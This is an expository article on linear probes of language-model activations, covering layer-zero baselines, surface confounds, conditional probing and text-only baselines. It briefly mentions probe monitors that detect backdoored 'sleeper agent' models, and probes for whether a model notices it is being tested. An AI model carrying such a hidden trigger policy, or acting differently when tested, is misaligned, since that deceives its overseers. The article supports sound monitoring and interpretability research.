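# Does a probe read a model's internal state or the surface of its input? Layer-zero baselines and anisotropy controls

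## What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a frozen neural network. It takes a vector of activations and predicts a property of the input or of the network's behaviour, such as whether a sentence is true or whether the model is about to answer wrongly. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Researchers have since applied probes to language models, first to predict parts of speech and later to predict truth, deception, emotion and awareness of being tested. Whether a high score is evidence of an internal state, as is often assumed, depends on what else could have produced it. An internal state here means a condition that the model computes from its input and that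 goes beyond simple features of the text.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is the token's embedding, and in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, or layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). In each block, attention moves information between positions, so a token's vector comes to depend on other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

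Both components add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the vector after layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out normalisation steps):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input embedding. It is still a summand of the vector at layer 20 unless an intervening block has cancelled it, so a probe on deep activations may have fairly direct access to the word itself.

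### The probe and its score

For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a weight vector with one entry per dimension, and $b$ a single number, the bias. The logistic function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs fit the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an input lies. With more than two classes a matrix takes the place of $w$; for a numerical target σ drops out.

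A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of its training examples, even a random one, if there are fewer examples than dimensions and the activations are not in a degenerate arrangement. The training score is then worthless, so researchers report the score on held-out examples. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) build probes for concepts such as ambition and envy, using 70% of their examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Held-out examples reveal memorisation, but they don't reveal whether a probe relies on a cue that runs through the whole dataset, because the test examples contain that cue too.

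Accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe gets right, misleads when the labels are lopsided: if 90% of the examples are negative, a constant "no" scores 90%. Some papers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a numerical target such as a latitude or a date, the usual measure is

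$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and a bad probe can fall below 0 on held-out data.

None of these numbers means much alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the point about R²: a value of 0.6 may reflect only what the input already gives away. How much hangs on the comparison is visible in *Confidence Without Cause*, a paper on *Confidence Without Cause* (2026)

 

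*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses hidden states to predict which families of physics questions expose a model's sensitivity to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC is 0.11 higher than that of a classifier on word frequencies, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline that uses only entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141 over 135 families, so the probe has no detectable advantage over entropy.

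### Which layer, which token

A model produces one vector per token per layer. For a 100-token prompt, Llama-3-8B produces 3,300 vectors, counting the embeddings as a layer, and the researcher has to choose which to probe.

The reading position is the token, or the average over tokens, whose activation the probe receives. In models with causal attention, the vector at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t* (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The last token is a common choice because only its vector can depend on the whole text. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) instead averages over all tokens at every layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues try both. They also run their ambition probe along a story word by word, at layer 13, and its output rises above 0.5 where a passage implies ambition and falls afterwards.

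Papers usually probe many layers and report the curve of scores or its peak. If the researcher picks the peak using the test data, its score tends to overstate somewhat how well that layer would do on fresh data, because it is the best of 33 noisy scores.

Layer zero means the token embeddings that enter the first transformer block, before any attention or other mixing between tokens. It is the $h_0$ of the sum above. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding at this point, so its layer-zero vector at the last token also encodes the length of the text. Llama models encode position later, inside attention. Some papers and software libraries use the number 0 for the output of the first block, which is not layer zero as defined here because attention has already mixed the tokens.

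What layer zero contains depends on the reading position. At the last token it is one word without context, and Abdelwahab and colleagues found accuracy there close to 50%, as they had expected. An average over tokens is a different object. Let $c_v$ be the number of times vocabulary item $v$ occurs among $N$ tokens, and $e_v$ its embedding. Leaving position vectors aside, the probe computes

$$w \cdot \bar{h}_0 + b = \sum_v \frac{c_v}{N}\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

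before the logistic step. Each vocabulary item gets a fixed score, and the probe averages the scores over the text. This is a word-counting classifier. It has no access to word order, and it can still do very well wherever the label goes with vocabulary.

### Why the information is always there

After training, a model is a fixed function from text to activations. (Sampling makes the next token random, but a sampled token then becomes part of the text.) Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew out what this implies for probing. They treated a probe as an estimate of mutual information,

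$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

the amount by which uncertainty about the label $T$ shrinks for someone who learns the activations $R$. The data-processing inequality is a theorem to the effect that processing can lose information but never create it. If $S$ is the text and $R$ is a function of $S$, then

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

No layer holds more information about a label than the text does. Alain and Bengio had made the same observation about images.

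Pimentel and colleagues noted that if no two texts produce the same activations, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations, so the inequality becomes an equality. They assumed that this condition holds for BERT, an early language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. Under mild conditions, and with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token, and training preserves this. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collision in any model or layer they tested. They also reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, using the vectors at all positions of one layer.

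The claim that "the information is present" is then true before anyone trains a probe. It is as true of the third word of the prompt as of any belief or emotion, so it cannot by itself show that the model computed anything. The same applies to labels about the model's own behaviour. Whether a model answers a question correctly depends on its weights, but the weights are the same for every example in the dataset, so differences in the label come only from differences in the text.

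The inequality compares a layer with the whole text, but a probe usually receives a single vector, which can gain information with depth. At layer zero, the last token's vector holds only one word. A few blocks later, attention has added information about earlier words. If the accuracy of a last-token probe rises from chance at layer zero to 90% at layer 10, the probe may have gained only access to those earlier words.

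### What depth can add

Deeper layers can make information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the danger only from the picture. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that the error of a linear probe for the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, although the layers could not have added information about the class.

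Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score shows that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the two are no different in terms of information, so one should always use the strongest probe available. That follows if the aim is to measure information, but the data-processing argument has already settled that question. If the aim is to learn what form the model has put the information into, the probe has to be weak, and the score depends on how weak. Pimentel and colleagues conceded that ease of extraction is hard to define rigorously and did not attempt a definition. Their estimates also departed from the theory. For parts of speech in Turkish, they found BERT's vectors 4.2% less informative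 than context-free word vectors, which the theory rules out, and they attributed this to limited training data.

A linear probe is the usual compromise, and its score needs to be compared with that of a simpler classifier. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a case where the hidden states seem to add information that simpler classifiers miss. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B classify what capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, they beat a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, by 12 to 23 percentage points. They also beat a sentence-embedding model, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

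### Decodable, represented, used

Papers often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a label is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it from activations on held-out data. That can be enough for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe linear detectors that reached an AUROC above 0.99 on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the input activates a hidden policy. Such a monitor has to fire at the right moments, and why it fires matters less as long as the inputs resemble the test data.

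Claiming that a model represents a property goes further than claiming that a probe can decode it. It means that the model has computed the property, beyond what simple features of the text supply. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how large the gap between the two can be. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, trained to pick out prompts that lead to "derail" responses, peaks at a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe reaches 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that never produced those responses, because the prompts that lead to them are more ambiguous to begin with. The remaining 14 points or so may reflect something specific to the larger model, but the paper acknowledges that part of this margin may come from a more detailed encoding of the same prompt.

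A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, because activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A model uses a property if its representation of that property affects its output. Testing this requires an intervention such as steering, in which the researcher adds a vector to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues count claims of causal relevance among the inappropriate uses of probing. They also warn against concluding from a low probe score that a property is absent.

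### Surface confounds and anisotropy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. She collects 1,000 benchmark questions and 1,000 user messages, trains a probe at layer 20 to tell them apart, and gets 98% accuracy on held-out examples. But nearly all the benchmark questions end in four lettered options, and almost none of the user messages do, so a script that searches for "(A)" would score about as well. The multiple-choice format is a surface confound, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset and that simple counting can detect. Because of it, the experiment can't show whether the model registers that it is being tested. Probing a deeper layer would not help, since the format is recoverable there too.

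Real datasets have the same problem in less obvious forms. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. If a benchmark combines easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label, and a probe can succeed by detecting a mention of 2025. The question's domain, length and keywords can also reveal the label.

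Anisotropy is the uneven spread of activations over the available directions, with much of their length along a few directions that nearly all inputs share. Unrelated inputs can therefore have similar activations, and an effect that a researcher attributes to one meaningful direction may come from this shared geometry.

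## The layer-zero baseline

A surface confound is already in the input, so the most direct way to look for it is to probe the vectors the model starts from. The layer-zero baseline is the score of the same probe trained on token embeddings instead of deep activations. If a probe for test awareness scores 98% at layer 20 and 97% on the embeddings, context-free word vectors could account for nearly all of its success, and the 98% is almost no evidence that the model has computed anything about being tested. The baseline takes little extra compute, because the embeddings come from the same run as the deep activations, but it is easy to build in a way that makes it useless.

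### The procedure

The comparison works only if the layer is the one thing that varies.

1. Fix the examples and divide them into training, validation and test sets before extracting anything. Two versions of the same sentence belong on the same side of the split.
2. Run each text through the model once. Save the vector at the chosen reading position from the embeddings and from the output of every block. For Llama-3-8B this gives 33 sets of vectors with identical labels.
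3. Bring the vectors of all layers to a common scale, using only the training examples to work out the scaling.
4. Train a separate probe of the same type on each set, with the same regularisation and several random seeds.
5. Score every probe on the same test examples and plot the whole curve, layer zero included.

The scaling in step 3 matters because of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The grammaticality probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, minimises

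$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid s_i)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the first term measures the misfit to the labels $y_i$ of the sentences $s_i$, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Activations usually grow longer with depth. If the vectors at layer 20 are ten times as long as the embeddings, weights a tenth the size produce the same outputs and incur a hundredth of the penalty. The same α then holds back the layer-zero probe much more than the deep one, and the baseline comes out too low. An alternative is to tune α separately at each layer on the validation set, with the same list of candidate values everywhere.

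The off-by-one error mentioned earlier, where "layer 0" is actually the output of the first block, is also simple to check for. In a Llama model, a given token has the same layer-zero vector in every text. If the vector varies, attention has already acted on it.

Reporting only the best layer's accuracy leaves out the comparison with layer zero. If accuracy peaks at 100% at layer 20, it could have started at 50% or been 100% from the embeddings on. The difference between two layers also needs its own error bar. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of 1 or 2 points over layer zero may be noise.

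### Last token or average

The reading position determines what the baseline tests, even when it is the same at every layer. At the last token, the layer-zero score depends entirely on the final token of each text.

Suppose the researcher with the benchmark questions and user messages wraps all 2,000 texts in a chat template, so that every text ends in the same marker, which opens the model's turn. The layer-zero vectors are then identical, so the probe gives the same answer for every text and its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. She might conclude that the surface of the text doesn't reveal the label, although a search for "(A)" separates the two classes almost perfectly. Now suppose she leaves out the template, and the benchmark questions all end in "Answer:" while the user messages end in a full stop or a question mark. The same baseline now scores about 100%, and the lettered options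 affect neither result.

Real studies come close to the first case. The grammaticality probe reads the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark. A full stop can end a grammatical or an ungrammatical sentence, so a layer-zero baseline there would be near chance whatever words came before.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, report a jump in probe accuracy that probably has this cause. They trained probes on the final token to identify the language of a sentence (English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese), with 5,000 training sentences per language. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy is 20.0% at layer zero, which is chance for five languages, and 99.8% after one block. They attribute the jump to an early reorganisation of the model's representations and conclude that models don't tell languages apart by surface features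 of the script.

But the language of a sentence is about as superficial as a property of text can be, and can often be identified by counting words like "the", "der" and "que". The layer-zero scores also suggest that the probe's input contained no information about the language. In OpenMath2-8B, another of their six models, the scores for the five languages are exactly 0, 0, 20, 40 and 40%. A probe that receives the same vector for every sentence must predict the same language every time, so in each training run one language scores 100% and the others 0%. Averages over five such runs would be multiples of 20%. If the final position did hold the same token in every sentence, the first block only had to add some information about the earlier words for the scores to rise. A probe trained on the average of the embeddings would probably have scored near the maximum at layer zero.

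The second way to build the baseline is to use that average, which turns the probe into a word-counting classifier. The choice can matter a lot, as the "ambition" probe of Abdelwahab and colleagues shows. They had a language model write pairs of sentences to a common template, one expressing ambition and one not, and removed pairs that contained "ambition", "aspire" or related words. In one pair, the positive example is about reaching a million followers this year, and the negative one is about needing the followers to see something. In Llama-3-8B, the layer-zero probe scores close to 50% at the last token and 87% on the average over tokens. The remaining pairs evidently still contained many other words that go with ambition.

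The last-token probe scores 81% after the first block, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Measured against the last-token baseline, depth seems to add about 42 points. Measured against the averaged baseline, it adds 5. (Averaged activations do somewhat better than the last token at most layers, so a comparison of averages with averages might give a little more than that.)

Abdelwahab and colleagues noticed the resemblance to a bag of words and argued that it does not hold in longer texts. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appears only in the two sentences that join the paragraphs. The output of a last-token probe at layer 13 rises at those two sentences, but the output of a probe on the running average of all tokens so far does not. They take this as evidence that the model does more than count words. But the running average also used layer-13 activations,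 in which attention had already mixed information between words. The second probe failed because it averaged over a whole story, whichever layer the vectors came from. A fair baseline for the last-token probe would be a layer-zero average over the current sentence alone.

A probe that reads the last token needs two layer-zero baselines, one trained on the last token's embedding and one on the average of all the token embeddings. The first shows whether the two classes can be separated by their final tokens. The second is an exception to the rule that a baseline should read the same position as the probe, but it tests whether word frequencies alone would have been enough to separate the classes, which is usually the more important question.

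A regularised probe may also miss a single decisive word in a 2,000-token prompt, because that word contributes only one part in 2,000 to the average. Averaging hides the length of a text too, unless the average includes a token that occurs exactly once in every text, such as a start marker. That token's share of the average shrinks as the text grows. The probe also cannot score each vocabulary item independently. On Llama-3-8B, it has only 4,096 weights to score about 128,000 items, so words with similar embeddings get similar scores. The probe therefore fits the training data less flexibly than an ordinary word-count classifier, but it can handle words that it never saw in training.

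### Why words remain readable in deep layers

A confound at layer zero matters to a probe at layer 20 only if the probe can still read it there. The residual stream makes this likely, but the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't imply that a linear probe can recover the words, so this has to be tested empirically.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured it in versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and in two sentence-embedding models. At each layer, they trained a linear map to recover a token's input embedding from the activation at its position. The probe's prediction is the vocabulary item whose embedding is closest in direction to the map's output. They initialized the map as the identity and used a weak penalty to keep it from moving far from there. They trained it on 50-token passages from Wikipedia articles.

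The probe identifies the token very well in the earliest layers. Its accuracy falls to a low around the middle of the network, partly recovers in later layers, and drops again near the output. So information about the word doesn't steadily give way to information about meaning, and a probe at three quarters of the depth may have better access to individual words than one at half the depth.

Surface confounds can still affect probes in the middle layers. A confound typically requires only a coarse distinction, which is much easier than picking the exact token out of a whole vocabulary. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) predicted two properties of words in 25 models: the lemma (the dictionary form, so "walk" for "walked") and the inflection, such as tense or number. Linear classifiers for the lemma start at an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 and then decline, from 0.9 to 0.3 in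 DeBERTa-v3-Large, although accuracy stays fairly high in Pythia-6.9B. Small neural networks lose less accuracy, so part of the decline comes from a change in how the lemma is encoded, not from lost information. For inflection, linear classifiers stay between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in nearly all the models. If most of the deceptive statements in a dataset are in the past tense and most of the honest ones in the present, a linear probe can probably detect the difference in tense at any depth.

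Both studies read each word at its own position, so they don't show how well an earlier word can still be read at the last token. A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues tests this indirectly. They compared whole sentences in groups of three: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the original's words with a different meaning. The model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. One original is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and in its distractor the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. The two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged embeddings at layer zero are identical.

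Failures become rarer in the later layers but occur at every depth, whether the activations are averaged across tokens or taken from the last token. On the factual prompts, the last token does consistently worse than the average. Instruction tuning helps only in the second half of the network. Even the embedding models, which separate the factual prompts almost perfectly, do poorly when only an attribute or a relation changes. The failure rate is highest around the middle of the network, where exact token identity is hardest to read. Similar wording evidently still makes activations more similar in layers where a linear probe can no longer reliably identify the words.

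### A label that no word count can predict

If individual words predict the label, the researcher can choose a different label that no single word predicts. The standard construction is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, a dataset can cross the polarity of an adjective with the presence of a negation and label each phrase by its overall sentiment. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative, and all four kinds appear equally often.

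Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and outputs "positive" when the scores add up to more than zero. Let $g$ be the score of "wonderful", $t$ the score of "terrible", $n$ the score of "not", and $c$ the total score of the rest of the template.

| Phrase | Correct label | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | $c+g$ |
| not terrible | positive | $c+t+n$ |
| terrible | negative | $c+t$ |
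| not wonderful | negative | $c+g+n$ |

To be right every time, the classifier needs the first two totals above zero and the last two below. But the first two add up to $2c+g+t+n$, and so do the last two. That sum can't be both above and below zero, so the classifier gets at least one of the four cases wrong, whatever scores it uses. The same is true for averaged embeddings, because multiplying an averaged score by the number of tokens keeps its sign and turns it back into a sum, with the bias counted once per token.

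The proof caps accuracy at 75%, since a probe can still classify three of the four cases correctly. A logistic-regression probe tends to score near 50%. Every word occurs equally often in both classes, so no word's score reduces the training loss on average, and the loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. With averaged vectors this is only approximately true, because a negation makes the text one token longer. A layer-zero score well above 75% therefore indicates a mistake in the construction, such as a template in which another word correlates with the label.

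Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. It is a small personal study published as a blog post, so its numbers warrant caution. Leung first probed plain sentiment, using positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing. No test adjective appeared in training, but the probe on averaged activations still scored 100% at layer zero and stayed at or near 100% through the whole network. Keeping the vocabularies apart did not help because "glorious" is close to "wonderful" in the embedding space.

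Then he crossed polarity with negation, using 192 prompts for training and 64 for testing, and got this curve:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With 64 test prompts, the standard error near chance is about 6 points, so the ups and downs over the first three blocks may be noise, but the rise from layer 4 onwards is much too large to be. Both experiments reach 100%, so reporting only the best layer would have made them look the same. In the second experiment, the model must have combined the adjective with the negation somewhere in the first eight blocks, because the embeddings don't contain the combination in a form that a linear probe can read. Leung adds that the curve shows where the combination becomes readable, but not which components produce it.

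### Conditional probing

Few concepts are as clean as exclusive-or, and most curves fall between Leung's two. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses probes to sort prompts into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive demands that runs from remembering to creating. Accuracy is already well above chance (16.7%) in the earliest layers, which the paper attributes to lexical cues, and it climbs further with depth. The paper takes this rise as evidence that the layers progressively refine a representation of cognitive depth. Whether they do depends on how much of the later score is new, which researchers usually measure by subtracting the baseline from the deep score.

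Subtracting layer-zero accuracy from a deeper layer's accuracy can badly understate what the deeper layer adds. Suppose a probe has to predict the parts of speech of 100 words. Ninety have only one possible tag, and ten are ambiguous between two equally common tags. A layer-zero probe gets the 90 right and half of the ambiguous ones, for 95%. Now suppose a deep layer encodes the correct tags for the ten ambiguous words, based on context, but no longer holds anything about the other 90. A probe on that layer gets the ten right and perhaps 30 of the rest by guessing the most common tag, for 40%. The difference is −55 points, even though the deep layer contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

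Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe both vectors. Let $B$ be the baseline vector, $\phi(X)$ the deep activation for the text $X$, and Perf the score of a probe on held-out data. The conditional probing performance is

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

where the semicolon means that one vector is appended to the other, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that fills the place of the missing activation. The deep layer now only has to supply what the baseline lacks. In the imaginary example the combined probe reaches 100%, and the gain is 5 points.

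The formula also has an interpretation in terms of information. Mutual information ignores how easy a label is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues instead use 𝒱-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes 𝒱 can extract. The remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$ given the vector $R$ is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

which is the lowest average prediction error (measured in bits, if the logarithm has base 2) that any probe in the family can achieve. Conditional probing estimates how much this uncertainty falls when the probe receives the deep activation in addition to the baseline. The fall is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)$, the uncertainty with the baseline alone, minus $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid [B;\phi(X)])$, the uncertainty with both vectors. This quantity can grow with depth even when mutual information doesn't.

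The experiments use older models, but they show that the choice of method can change a conclusion. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has one layer of context-free embeddings and two contextual layers above it. Subtraction gives 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information already present in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve blocks, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information available at layer zero decays, while the information the model adds persists into deeper layers. The two methods agree for named entities and sentiment.

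For a last-token probe on a current model, a sensible $B$ would be the average of the embeddings over the whole text. Abdelwahab and colleagues didn't set out to run this test, but their accuracies roughly bound its result for ambition. If the combined probe does at least as well as the last-token probe alone, it gains at least 5 points over the averaged baseline. It can't gain more than 13, because the baseline is 13 points short of a perfect score.

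The combined probe has twice as many inputs, so with a few hundred examples it may overfit, and the gain can even be negative. Careful regularisation and more data both help. However much data there is, the gain still covers everything the deep layer adds to a linear reading of $B$, which may include the internal state under study, word order or the layout of the prompt.

### What high and low scores mean

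A high layer-zero score reflects the dataset. If averaged embeddings predict the label with 97% accuracy, a deep probe will probably score at least about that much whether or not the model has the internal state in question, so the probe's success doesn't help decide whether the state is present. Nor does the high baseline show that the state is absent. Leung's first curve was flat at 100%, so that dataset could not reveal whether Gemma 3 1B does anything with sentiment beyond looking up words. The second experiment, on the same model, showed it combining adjectives with negations within a few blocks.

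The layer-zero baseline still depends on the model, which learned in training to place the embeddings of words like "glorious" and "wonderful" close together. A probe that succeeds at layer zero has found this knowledge about words, which may be interesting in itself. But claims about beliefs, emotions or awareness of being tested need further evidence, because they concern how the model interprets a particular text.

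A low layer-zero score, even with averaged embeddings, is evidence only against explanations that add up individual words. It doesn't rule out confounds that require even a little context. For example, if the question always comes before the passage in one class and after it in the other, the words are the same, so the averaged layer-zero vectors of a Llama model don't differ between the classes. After a few blocks of attention, however, a probe could easily detect the difference. Tests that use negated adjectives have a similar weakness, because a classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words treats "not wonderful" as a single feature and can learn its label. Baselines built on such word sequences are a natural next step.

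A late rise in the curve does not rule out these shallow cues. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a last-token curve in Qwen3-14B that starts near chance and reaches 100% only at layer 32 of 40, but traced the separation to the format of the tasks.

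## Text-only baselines, floors and ceilings

A text-only baseline is a control that can directly detect a cue like the task format that Sahoo and colleagues found. It is a classifier trained and tested on the same examples and labels as the probe, but given only the text and none of the model's activations. It can use features that averaged embeddings leave out, such as pairs of adjacent words, line breaks and prompt length. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model has computed anything. Anyone can build this baseline for an old paper whose texts and labels are public, without running the model.

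### From word counts to sentence embeddings

The simplest text-only baselines use a few numbers per text, such as its length, the number of digits, or whether it mentions a year. These features catch crude differences in format, and their weights show which ones predict the label, but they miss any cue the researcher didn't think to include.

Word counts need less foresight, because every word in the training texts becomes a feature with its own weight. Most papers also weight the counts by rarity. In its basic form, this weighting, called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), is

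$$\text{tfidf}(v,d)=\text{tf}(v,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(v)}$$

where $\text{tf}(v,d)$ is how often word $v$ occurs in text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\text{df}(v)$ is the number of texts that contain $v$. A word that occurs in every text gets the value 0, and a word that occurs in one text out of 1,000 has its count multiplied by about 6.9. Like the scale of layer-zero vectors, the weighting matters because of regularisation: enlarging a rare word's feature makes the word cheaper to use.

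Adding bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, gives the classifier a little information about word order, enough to classify Leung's negated adjectives if the same pairs occur in training. Character n-grams are overlapping strings of a few letters, spaces and punctuation marks. They capture word endings, spelling habits and layout, and unlike word counts they also work on words that never occurred in training. For example, a classifier can use the ending "-ville" to infer that an unfamiliar place is probably not in Japan.

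These classifiers learn only from their training labels, whereas a sentence-embedding model also draws on its pretraining. *Structured but Silent* uses one called E5 to turn each query into a single vector, then trains a logistic regression on the vectors. E5 has learned from its own training text which words have similar meanings, and it takes word order into account. If a probe beats this baseline, we can rule out much of what topic and paraphrase could explain, which we can't do if it only beats word counts.

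### When a baseline is no longer surface

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests probes that predict, just before the first word of the answer, how a model will respond to each of 784 factual questions. It compares them with four baselines of increasing strength. The first is TF-IDF on the question. The second uses numerical features of the text, the third adds the question's domain (science, history, culture or cinema), and the fourth adds a category that the benchmark's author assigned: well known, obscure, or later than the training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answers 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those later than the cutoff.

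The last of these is no longer a surface baseline, because judging whether a fact is obscure takes knowledge of the world. The paper calls the category a difficulty oracle. If a probe only matches this baseline, the model may still represent how hard the question is, but the result counts against the more specific claim that the activations indicate whether the model knows this particular answer.

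A knowledgeable enough baseline can predict almost anything that the text determines. A large language model can classify "Paris is in Germany" as false from the text alone, so a truth probe on another model could at best tie with it. That tie would not be evidence against a representation of truth, because two models that both represent truth would also tie. Baselines for claims about a property of the text, such as its truth or topic, are therefore informative only if they are too simple to compute that property. A strong text-only baseline is a fair comparison when the claim is about the model itself, such as whether it is about to refuse. The baseline has no access to the model's weights, so if it predicts refusal as well as the probe does, the prompt alone was enough to make the prediction.

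A probe on a smaller model is one such strong baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died, and recorded that the model asked for clarification or otherwise derailed on 42 of them. A probe on the 70B model's activations at the last prompt token predicts which requests derail it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 on, its accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. The probe on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.72 when predicting the 70B model's behavior.

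The 0.63 isn't much use as a floor. It is the only 70B score for which the paper doesn't claim an advantage over shuffled labels, and with 100 prompts its standard error is about 5 points. It also may not come from layer zero as defined here. If a chat template ended every prompt with the same token, the layer-zero score would be exactly 0.5, so 0.63 would suggest that attention had already brought in information from earlier tokens.

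The 1B model is a much stricter baseline because its last-token vector depends on the whole prompt and it understands English reasonably well. Comparing against it controls for prompt ambiguity that any competent model would represent. The remaining gap of about 14 points is roughly two and a half standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so it is probably real, although a finer encoding of the same prompt may account for part of it. The baseline could also be too strict, because if the 1B model would itself ask for clarification on these prompts, its activations may contain the state under study. A better control would be an equally capable model that rarely asks, such as DeepSeek-R1, which derailed on only 4 of the 100 requests.

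### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A lead of 5 points over a baseline means little without knowing how large the lead could have been. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, and going from 90% to 95% removes half. Garg proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. Let $T$ be the target, $I$ the full input that the model received, and $O$ a restricted description of that input which the researcher declares in advance, such as its word counts. For a numerical target, the floor $F$ and the ceiling $C$ are

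$$F=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb E[T\mid O])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},\qquad C=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb E[T\mid I])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

where $\mathbb E[T\mid O]$ is the best possible prediction of the target from $O$, and $\mathbb E[T\mid I]$ the best possible prediction from the whole input. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor can reach from $O$, and the ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor can reach from $I$. By the data-processing argument, no probe can beat the ceiling. A probe can easily score below the floor, on the other hand, because the floor is only the level above which a score starts to count as evidence.

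The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

$$U_H=\frac{R^2-F}{C-F}$$

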